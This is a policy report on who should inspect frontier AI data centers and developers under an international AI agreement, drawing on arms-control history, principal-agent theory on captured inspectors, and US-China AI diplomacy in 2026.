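# Who Should Inspect Frontier AI Facilities: Government Inspectors, Private Monitors and the Sovereignty Objections to Foreign Inspectors

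## What inspectors would check, and who could employ them

An international agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would bar each party from activities it could carry out in secret and might gain from, so each would want evidence that the others were complying. Arms control specialists call gathering and judging this evidence verification. Many treaties have given part of that work to inspectors, who visit a site, examine it and report. For AI, inspectors would visit "frontier AI facilities", which are the large data centers that train or run the most capable models and the premises of the companies that develop those models.

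Who these inspectors should be is an open question. A treaty organization or a government could send its own officials, or it could approve private firms and rely on their reports. A state might refuse either kind of inspector, citing sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. The choice matters more for some inspection tasks because they expose far more than others.

### Why inspectors would start with the chips

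A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers slightly at each pass. The largest models require thousands of specialized chips, which must exchange results quickly enough to work as one machine. Engineers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of that year took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. An agreement could cap the FLOP used in any one training run.

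A ceiling on computation is a rough proxy for danger. As algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces more capable models, so a fixed ceiling becomes less strict. The ceiling is still attractive because computation requires hardware, which inspectors can find and count.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. A hidden data center may be hard to detect, and a violator could spread one training run across many modest ones. Chips come from a narrow supply chain that governments could monitor from the factory onward. Tracking fails if smugglers can divert chips before anyone counts them, so Wasil and colleagues would also send inspectors to chip factories.

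### At the data center

On a first visit, inspectors would count the chips and compare the total with the operator's declaration. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report adds examining chips for tampering, auditing the site's security and installing cameras for continuous monitoring. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart did this work. It argues that AI development on its present course will probably kill everyone, and it wants governments to be able to stop that development. Inspectors could also put tamper-evident seals on racks and doors, as nuclear inspectors do on containers and equipment, to show at the next visit whether anyone had opened them.

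These checks require no new technology. Scher and Thiergart contrast them with chips that report their own location, which would remove the need for a visit but depend on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

A count establishes how much a data center could do. It reveals little about what the data center has been doing, since most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs before they could detect a forbidden training run. With logs, the operator can attempt what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting:

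unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours elapsed) − chip-hours that inspectors have verified

The operator passes if the computing that inspectors can't account for is too small for a forbidden run. Suppose the ceiling is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible round figure for an AI chip of the early 2020s. One chip then performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations in an hour, and a run at the ceiling takes about 7 million chip-hours, or a month's work for 10,000 chips. A data center with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. A forbidden run could use less than 1 percent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent, and an even larger share if the chips were faster.

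Inspectors could not rely on the operator's logs alone. They could rerun a sample of the logged jobs to see whether the results match, but they would need a computer that both sides trust not to leak the code. They could also try to infer the type of work from power consumption, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state determined to deceive. The two are more hopeful about restricting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything outside, which is fast enough to send out text but too slow for the group to take part in a large training run. An inspector could check much of this by looking at the cabling.

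### At the developer

On a visit to the company, inspectors could interview staff, audit documents and training transcripts, and possibly review code, according to Wasil and colleagues. They favor regular face-to-face interviews because a violator could block employees from contacting an inspector on their own initiative. Regular interviews also let inspectors speak to an engineer without marking that engineer as an informant.

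Inspectors might also watch tests of a model's abilities or run the tests themselves. They would first have to establish that the tested model is the one the company actually uses, not a weaker substitute. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that could be set to accept only code both sides have approved. Even when the model is the right one, a test can measure its abilities poorly. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them, so a reassuring test result deserves less confidence than a correct chip count.

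Some of these tasks are much more intrusive than others. A chip count reveals the size of a data center, which satellite images and electricity records may already have suggested. Code, training records and conversations with engineers could reveal how to build the model. A government that would let a foreign official count chips might well refuse that official access to the code, records and engineers.

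### Four questions about an inspector

An inspector's independence depends on who employs them, who chose them for the site, who pays for the visit and who receives the report. The table compares the main candidates on all four points.

| Inspector | Who employs them? | Who chooses them for a site? | Who pays? | Who receives the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-on-party inspector | The government of another party | That government, from names the host state has accepted | The governments, as their treaty divides the cost | The inspecting government |
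| Treaty-body inspectorate | The organization that administers the treaty | The organization, from names the host state has accepted | Member states, through their contributions | The organization, which informs its members |
| National regulator | The host state | The regulator | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The regulator, and other states only if it shares the report |
| Another intergovernmental body | That body | Usually that body | Its own members, or the treaty body | That body, then the treaty body |
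| Certified monitor | A private firm or nonprofit | The public authority or the inspected company | The public authority or the inspected company | Either or both |

These are typical answers, and a treaty could vary any of them. The host state is the state where the site is located. In party-on-party inspection, officials from a rival state inspect the host's sites, as American and Russian officials did at each other's nuclear bases under the START treaties. MIRI mentions this model for data centers. A treaty-body inspectorate uses a permanent international staff instead. A national regulator inspects facilities in its own country, which is simple to arrange, but other states then have to rely on a government that may itself be violating the treaty. The fourth row covers cases such as a regional organization that already inspects its members and passes its findings to a global one.

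The certified monitor, a private body that a public authority has approved to inspect and report, is the least settled of the five. The inspected company has little influence over the monitor if the authority assigns it, pays it and receives its report directly. If the company hires the monitor, the monitor has an incentive to keep the company as a client. In recent American practice, the company tends to do the hiring. On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that companies in its voluntary AI accord had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies at that day's meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had already given access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

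### Direct and delegated inspection as ends of a range

Inspection is direct when the public authority that wants the information sends its own employees, and delegated when a separate body does the work on the authority's behalf. The same inspector can do both. A national regulator that enforces its own country's law is inspecting directly, but if a treaty organization accepts that regulator's reports instead of making its own visits, the organization has delegated the inspection.

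A treaty organization that hires a contractor is harder to classify. Suppose it has no staff who can examine AI chips, so it pays an engineering firm to supply technicians. The organization picks the sites, assigns the technicians and receives their measurements. This is delegation if judged by who employs the technicians, but on the other three questions it matches an inspectorate with its own staff. The inspected company has no more influence over the technicians than it would over officials.

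The organization could hire contractors to report facts or to judge compliance. If a technician reports 40,120 chips where the operator declared 40,000, the organization still has to judge whether the gap is a clerical error or a violation. A firm that issues a certificate of compliance has made that judgment itself, and an organization that sees only the certificate has little means of questioning it. An agreement could therefore have contractors count the chips and leave the judgment to the organization, or it could send officials to the most sensitive sites and contractors to the rest.

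### Sovereignty and consent

The sense of sovereignty relevant to inspection is a state's exclusive right to exercise public power on its own territory. Officials of another state or of an international organization may therefore inspect there only with its consent. A state can consent in advance, by joining a treaty that provides for inspections, or case by case, by agreeing to a particular visit. Accepting inspectors by treaty is a use of sovereignty rather than a loss of it, although the state may come to resent the agreement.

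Wasil and colleagues build their survey of ten verification methods around this fact. Five need no permission from the state under suspicion: satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Arms control specialists use the term "national technical means" for a state's own tools for watching others from outside. Two more methods depend on rules about how manufacturers build chips. The remaining three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers, which all need the state's approval. The outside methods have gaps, since a state could put a data center underground or disguise its power use. Wasil and colleagues expect a state's willingness to fill those gaps by admitting inspectors to depend on how much it distrusts the other parties and how much it fears AI itself.

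Consent can also be partial. A state may agree to routine inspections of sites it has declared but reject challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site at another state's request. It may also accept an inspectorate but object to individual inspectors through designation, the procedure for approving inspectors in advance.

Private monitors also face sovereignty objections. A company can invite a foreign auditor into its building, but its government controls the border, can forbid the company to share information and may regard an auditor who reports to a foreign authority as that authority's agent. Only inspection by the national regulator never requires admitting a foreigner. Certified monitors can come from different countries, however, so a state could insist on a domestic firm, and the other parties would then have to decide whether to believe that firm.

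### Where things stand in December 2026

No international agreement provides for inspecting AI facilities, although researchers have drafted treaties that would. Modest understandings between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the closest thing to a starting point.

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has three sentences on the subject and does not mention inspection. The White House described the same outcome but called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree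 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Even this channel depends on some domestic oversight. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. An inspector could find information that a government chose not to share through the channel.

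The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. The two sides held a first session in September during their economic consultations, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave November 27 as the date of the next. Earlier in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such testing is close to what inspectors would check, but each government would still be testing its own country's models.

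Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said on November 20 that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person's involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would do little to verify this pledge, because it concerns who makes a decision inside a military command.

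Trump's statements on international AI regulation are mixed. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that after the Shenzhen meeting he said both leaders wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. But he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a description that would probably fit an international inspectorate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

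## What theory predicts about inspectors' incentives and states' fear of exposure

Economists have long studied inspectors who fail to report what they find, and political scientists have studied states that turn inspectors away. Most of this work predates any serious proposal to inspect AI facilities, but it shows how each type of inspector could fail and why a host state may be unable to accept an inspector whom its rival trusts completely.

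### Captured inspectors and careless ones

An inspector usually works in a chain of three parties, in which a principal relies on a supervisor to watch an agent and report back. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of a production engineer who samples a worker's output for faulty pieces. Under an AI treaty, the principal would be the treaty organization or a government, the agent would be the company or state that runs the facility, and the supervisor would be the inspector.

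In this model, if the principal can see every payment, it can get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed wage, because the engineer then has no reason to lie. A fixed wage is no longer enough once the worker can reward the engineer in secret. If the principal has no other evidence of quality, the engineer always reports good work, and the principal would do just as well without an engineer. Outside evidence helps because the principal can compare it with the report. For an AI treaty, satellite images and chip sales records could provide that evidence.

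Secret rewards are seldom cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole's examples include defense contractors that give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. A private auditor may hope for next year's contract. These bargains are easiest to sustain in a long relationship, because the agent knows what it did and can check whether the supervisor covered for it, while the principal often can't tell. Tirole therefore expects organizations to rotate supervisors and hire outside firms for short assignments. On this reasoning, a private firm that a treaty body picks for a single visit may be less prone to collusion than an official who has dealt with the same company for ten years.

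An inspector can be captured and shield the inspected party, or can be careless and save effort by checking half the racks in a data center and signing for all of them. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, studies monitors whose work takes effort and whose observations nobody else sees, and proposes a contract that makes them accountable for their monitoring. A treaty body might attempt this by arranging with an operator to leave a few chips off a declaration, then checking whether the inspector reports them.

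Outsiders may be unable to tell a captured inspector from a careless one. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a bribe for a false report from an earlier bribe to stop looking. An inspector who takes the earlier bribe can truthfully report having found nothing. Threats can also keep inspectors silent, a problem examined in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014). If the authority acts on a report, the violator can guess who made it and retaliate. For example, a company could drop its auditor, or a host state could refuse an inspector's next visa.

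### When a violation does not pay

A party considering a violation will compare what it stands to gain with what it risks losing. The violation does not pay when

q × d × r × P ≥ G

In this condition, q is the chance that an inspector visits the site, d is the chance that the visiting inspector finds the violation, and r is the chance that the inspector then reports it truthfully. G is the violator's gain, and P is the penalty, including any of that gain the violator has to give up. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) starts from a similar comparison with a single chance of detection. Splitting that chance into three helps locate an inspector's weakness, because a shortage of staff lowers q, carelessness lowers d and capture lowers r.

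Invented figures illustrate the choice between a treaty body and a private firm. The treaty body's staff are honest but too few, so each site has a 20 percent chance of a visit in a given year. The private firm, hired by the company it inspects, visits every site. Both find a violation 60 percent of the time. The treaty staff report 95 percent of what they find, while the firm reports only 25 percent because it wants to keep its client. The authority could then add backchecks, which are unannounced repeat inspections by a second body. Researchers tried these on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Suppose that the fear of a backcheck raises the firm's reporting rate to 80 percent.

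| Inspector (invented figures) | q | d | r | q × d × r | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty staff | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.114 | 8.8 times the gain |
| Private firm | 1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 6.7 times the gain |
| Private firm with backchecks | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 2.1 times the gain |

The firm deters slightly better than the treaty staff because it visits every site, even though it hides three of every four violations it finds. The treaty body would have to visit 84 percent of sites with its own staff to deter as well as the firm does with backchecks. The firm does worse than the treaty staff if it reports less than 19 percent of what it finds (0.114 ÷ 0.6). Different figures would change which inspector deters better, so the example can't settle who should inspect. It does suggest that studies of real auditors should be checked for how often auditors report the violations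 they find.

The formula covers only sites that inspectors know about. At a secret data center q is zero, so an inspector's honesty makes no difference. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that if a state actively conceals its facilities, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents (a unit based on an Nvidia AI chip). Even the smallest of these would be large enough for the forbidden run in the compute accounting example.

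### Why a larger penalty may not be enough

A harsher penalty may not make up for the treaty staff having only an 11 percent chance of exposing a violation, because a company that faces a harsher penalty will also pay more for silence. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find that raising a manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer an auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the formula, r can therefore fall as P rises.

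Polinsky and Shavell calculate how much corruption can weaken deterrence. In their example, a $10,000 fine and an 11 percent chance of detection deter anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from an offense. They then suppose that enforcers take bribes worth 70 percent of the fine, and extort the same sum from innocent people by threatening false charges, at 30 percent of the rate at which they catch offenders. Now only people who would gain less than $539 are deterred. A larger fine still adds deterrence in this model, but only about half as much as it would with honest enforcers.

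False accusations weaken deterrence because they punish parties that obey. If an offender expects to lose $1,000 and an innocent person expects to lose $200, committing the offense adds only $800 to the expected loss. A monitor that depends on the company for its fees has little reason to accuse it falsely. Party-on-party inspectors might have a reason if their government would gain from discrediting a rival. If the treaty staff in the invented example also had a 3 percent chance of wrongly accusing a compliant party, the penalty would have to be about 12 times the gain instead of 8.8.

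Changing an inspector's pay has similar side effects. A reward for each reported violation makes bribes less attractive, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that it also encourages inspectors to frame the innocent. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) model a pollution inspector who decides how hard to look. They find that a higher penalty for corruption may cause more pollution, because the hope of a bribe gives the inspector a reason to search. They still consider bribery an inefficient incentive and conclude that society should eliminate it.

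Kofman and Lawarree suggest using both internal auditors, who in their model cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who are costly but never collude. Under the best contract, the external auditors may be sent at random, which is the reasoning behind a backcheck. This result assumes that external auditors cannot be corrupted, so whoever carries out backchecks should not also compete for the company's business.

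Economic theory sometimes favors delegated inspection over direct inspection. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, compares a principal who monitors in person with one who delegates to a supervisor using identical tools. The principal can't make a binding promise to monitor, and does better by delegating because this gives the principal better control over incentives. This holds even when the supervisor can collude with the agent. A treaty body could have a similar commitment problem if its members were reluctant to approve awkward visits, and a contractor with a standing duty to make them might be more dependable.

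### Access that reassures a rival can expose the host

In these models, a party that has kept the rules has little to fear from an honest inspector, yet states often do fear one. Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that military spending took about 2.2 percent of world production in 2016, and that rivals could save much of it by agreeing to limits. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why they don't, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse such access because it would also reveal their military weaknesses.

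In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches. The state that could arm will keep a deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the expected loss from cheating. S is the benefit that the deal creates. The cheater loses S if its attempt to arm succeeds and the new weapons become known (probability λ), or if the attempt fails but the other state detects it (probability τ). The right side is the expected gain, where W is the value of being newly armed, V is what the cheater would get after the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. δ discounts the future.

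This is the same comparison as in the deterrence formula, except that no court can set the penalty. The watching state can only withdraw the benefits of the deal, so a deal with small benefits is a weak deterrent. This makes the invented example more worrying, because a treaty may have no way to impose a penalty of nearly nine times the gain.

More access raises τ, so the inequality implies a minimum amount of access that will reassure the watching state. There is also a maximum. Beyond some point the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. A deal is therefore possible only if

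least access that reassures the rival ≤ most access the inspected state can tolerate

In this model, if inspections exposed only cheating, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected state could grant more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers' most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which they could monitor through espionage. These cases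 show that officials worried about exposure, but they may have had other motives, such as Iraq's plan to resume its programs once sanctions ended.

How much access a state will tolerate depends on what else inspectors might see. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be less difficult in a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites than in one where the military runs the sites and the government conceals much of public life. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China could therefore have very different reasons to worry about the same inspection.

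Coe and Vaynman's model has no inspector separate from the watching state, so it best fits states inspecting each other directly. A treaty-body inspectorate or a certified monitor could pass on only its conclusion, which would let the host state tolerate more access. Managed access, or negotiated limits on what inspectors see, has the same purpose. But the watching state would then have to trust an inspector it doesn't control, and would worry about capture. The model also treats inspection as free. That assumption is reasonable when the alternative is an arms race, but it leaves out the shortage of staff that could make private firms attractive.

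### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

With some technologies, states find it harder to reassure others without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might uncover. Some technologies changed over time, so the data contain 29 cases.

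| | Few uses | Many uses across the military and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement (2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970) | Exposure is the main obstacle, so states rely on outside observation or restricted visits (16 cases, including warships) |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Detection is the main obstacle, but states can often tolerate intrusive inspections (6 cases, including nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" in which agreements usually fail (5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and space technology after 1970) |

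The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no standing inspection system. Five cases is a small sample, and rivals can fail to agree for many reasons. Missiles are stronger evidence because they moved from one category to another. In 1964, American and Soviet space rockets and missiles still used similar equipment and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on a freeze failed. By the early 1970s, missiles were kept in underground silos and looked different from space rockets. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites were also improving, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasized the physical differences between the rockets.

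They conclude that efforts to control military AI will face insurmountable problems, since its purpose may be visible only in the code and the technology will spread through both armies and economies. They suggest that states regulate what others do with AI rather than what they possess. This prediction is an extrapolation, because AI is not among the 24 technologies studied and the data exclude components such as microprocessors. It also concerns agreements that restrict military uses, whereas a ceiling on all large training runs would require inspectors only to measure how much computation went into a model, not to tell whether it was military or commercial. Taking that measurement in a data center that serves many customers could still expose many of their secrets.

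Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic about AI development that depends on thousands of specialized chips. Baker argues that two preparations could reduce the problems to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. Researchers would need to develop secure, affordable ways to verify chips without exposing private data. Governments would need to set up an incomplete verification system early, with enough authority to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

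### Separating the signal from the secret

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this research to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and allow them to be monitored. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. Even this limited arrangement could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, which facilities do national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

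Daley's main requirement is "filterability". The evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else a monitor could learn, and the inspected party must be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. An inspector's promise to ignore other information would not meet this standard. Filterability would make the inspector's employer less important, because even a hostile inspector could leave with little beyond the evidence of compliance. Without it, a private firm may be no safer for the host than a foreign official, since a rival could hack the firm or recruit its staff.

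Better analysis of inspection data could make exposure worse. A long series of chip-hour totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, even if a single total looks harmless, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these data with power use, satellite images, hiring and scientific publications to estimate when a new model will be ready. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with more capable AI. The inspected state therefore has to consider the most that anyone might ever infer from what it hands over.

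Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears exposure restricts its data, leaving the other side less certain about compliance. The other side then asks for more access, and its domestic critics can point to the remaining doubt as proof that the agreement is unverifiable. In the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismology alone could not determine the right number, because the number also depended on how much uncertainty each government could accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections.

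No one yet knows whether engineers can achieve filterability against a determined state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but considers this far short of a system that could withstand a hostile government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of how a group of chips has worked without relying on a processor that both sides trust, but it does not address undeclared chips. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya presents a design for rival states as a working draft and invites specialists to find its mistakes.

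### Whether a lead is worth more than a deal

Coe and Vaynman assume that an arms race or a war destroys value, so that some verifiable deal would leave both sides better off. That may not hold for AI. A state might believe that reaching the most advanced systems first would give it a permanent advantage, worth more than anything a rival could offer. Daley accepts that a leading state with this belief would have no incentive to join a monitoring agreement, although a state that was behind might welcome one. Daley's proposal assumes that neither side expects a small lead to become lasting dominance.

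*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be self-defeating. It accepts that agreements on AI in general are unlikely to succeed because transparency conflicts with security. But it argues that states could reach an agreement limited to superintelligence, even if verification exposed more than they would like. This argument holds only if governments see the race as dangerous to themselves, and inspectors cannot persuade them of that.

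A government might also prefer restraint but doubt that its rival would reciprocate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and replied that he did not know, because China might not pause. Inspectors could reduce that doubt, provided that the United States believed their reports and China could tolerate their access.

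## Who inspected whom in past arms control agreements

Researchers have recently counted governments' choices of inspectors in many earlier arms control treaties. They used a database of agreements since 1817 built by a group at Uppsala University in Sweden. The group describes the database in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 the centre gave about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students two days to search the data for lessons about AI. Their results are rushed and sometimes imprecise about historical details, but the basic counts are useful.

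### How often each kind of inspector appears

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines 99 "verified compliance mechanisms" from 1959 to 2015. These are treaty provisions that let someone check a party's compliance, and one treaty may contain several. The multilateral counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Who inspects | Agreements between two parties | Agreements among more parties | All |
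|---|---|---|---|
| Officials of another party | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) | 78 |
| An institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%) | 21 |
| Total | 61 | 38 | 99 |

Of the 18 multilateral mechanisms that rely on an institution, 10 (26 percent of all multilateral mechanisms) use a body that the treaty created and 8 (21 percent) use an existing outside body. Multilateral agreements still most often have the parties inspect one another. Under the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, for example, certain members may send their own observers to one another's research stations.

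Chennery and colleagues find the 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements. Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, use the same database but count 33 agreements. The discrepancy doesn't affect the percentages, because both teams calculate them from the number of mechanisms.

Leklem and Maheshwari call inspection by an existing outside body "delegated". Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty. The term could mislead readers looking for a precedent for private auditors, because none of the three categories covers private firms. The counts therefore provide almost no evidence about certified monitors.

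Institutions have a much larger role in challenge inspections and are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge provisions that Chennery and colleagues found. If each provision is a separate mechanism, 43 percent of institutional mechanisms allow a challenge, compared with 5 percent of party-on-party ones. One likely reason is that a state can more easily dismiss an accusation when the accuser also does the inspecting. Another is that two rivals may not need a challenge procedure if each already has a yearly quota of short-notice visits, which it can use without accusing anyone. These figures cover what treaties permit, not how often challenge inspections were used.

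Chennery and colleagues report that institutional inspectors tend to have access to wider areas, while party-on-party inspectors examine particular items more closely. Leklem and Maheshwari add that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as parties do. But all 10 clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means are in two-party agreements.

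### Why the counts cannot rank inspectors

States chose the inspector to suit the treaty, so the existence of 78 party-on-party mechanisms does not show that this type works best. Two governments can inspect each other with one set of arrangements, but 100 governments form 4,950 pairs, so a worldwide treaty needs an institution even if its inspectors are no better. A fair comparison would require similar treaties with different inspectors, and a record of the violations that each type caught or missed.

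The 99 mechanisms also amount to fewer independent cases than the number suggests, because a treaty contributes about three on average and the choices within a treaty affect one another. Once Washington and Moscow had decided to inspect each other's missile bases, they were unlikely to bring in a neutral body to watch the same missiles being destroyed.

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing quality. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The top three are treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I (58.7), New START (56.8) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (53.7). The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which used IAEA inspectors, is fourth (48.8). Miars and colleagues attribute the top three scores to political symmetry, since each superpower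 had the same reasons to demand inspections and the same ability to insist on them. This explanation is plausible, but the score measures how much inspection the parties wrote down, not how much cheating the inspectors would have found.

Agreements with inspectors are unusual. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40 percent of the 128 agreements they studied had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with verified compliance in the 1990s and none in the following decade. Even if the record clearly favored one type of inspector, it might therefore reflect the end of the Cold War more than what the United States and China would accept now.

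Another team coded 128 agreements from the database in 2026 for the power to inspect, the burden of complying and the ability to contest a finding. The first two rose almost together, while the ability to contest lagged behind. Agreements between two parties had stronger inspection powers and heavier obligations than wider ones, which offered more consultation. The coding records whether a provision exists but not how its burden falls on different states, a frequent grievance about nuclear inspections. A company or state that an inspector wrongly accuses needs a way to answer, and the lag suggests that designers of an AI treaty could easily neglect to provide one.

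Under the INF Treaty, an inspector and an escort from the host state both signed the record of each measurement. Any question they could not settle on site went into the inspection report with the host's explanation, and either government could then take the dispute to a joint commission.

### Watching the factory gates

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty on December 8, 1987, and it entered into force on June 1, 1988. It banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. One of these was the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and was built in a factory at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. The same factory was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

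The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were hard to tell apart from outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, they had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage inside the canister, which was 2.87 meters for the SS-20 and 3.07 meters for the SS-25. American negotiators worried that the Soviet Union could ship the banned SS-20 in a canister for the permitted SS-25.

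The United States and the Soviet Union settled on continuous monitoring at the factory gate, known as portal monitoring. Under the treaty text in the Reagan Library (1987), the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the Votkinsk plant around the clock for 13 years. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but the Soviet Union had to send every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile through a single gate, where they could weigh and measure it. Eight times a year, they could look inside a missile canister of their choice, and they could use an imaging machine on the others.

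The Soviet Union got the same right at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which the United States offered "for reasons of reciprocity", according to the official history. The Soviet inspectors' job there was different from the Americans', although Leklem and Maheshwari write that they "did the same". Magna had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile, not whole missiles, and had stopped in 1987. The Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether any cargo was as large as a Pershing II first stage.

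The Magna plant is a relevant precedent for AI facilities because it was a working factory owned by a private company. About 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Magna was the only American defense plant that Soviet personnel inspected continuously, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The government fenced off the site, trained the company's employees in security and escorted the inspectors, so the company did not have to manage foreign officials alone.

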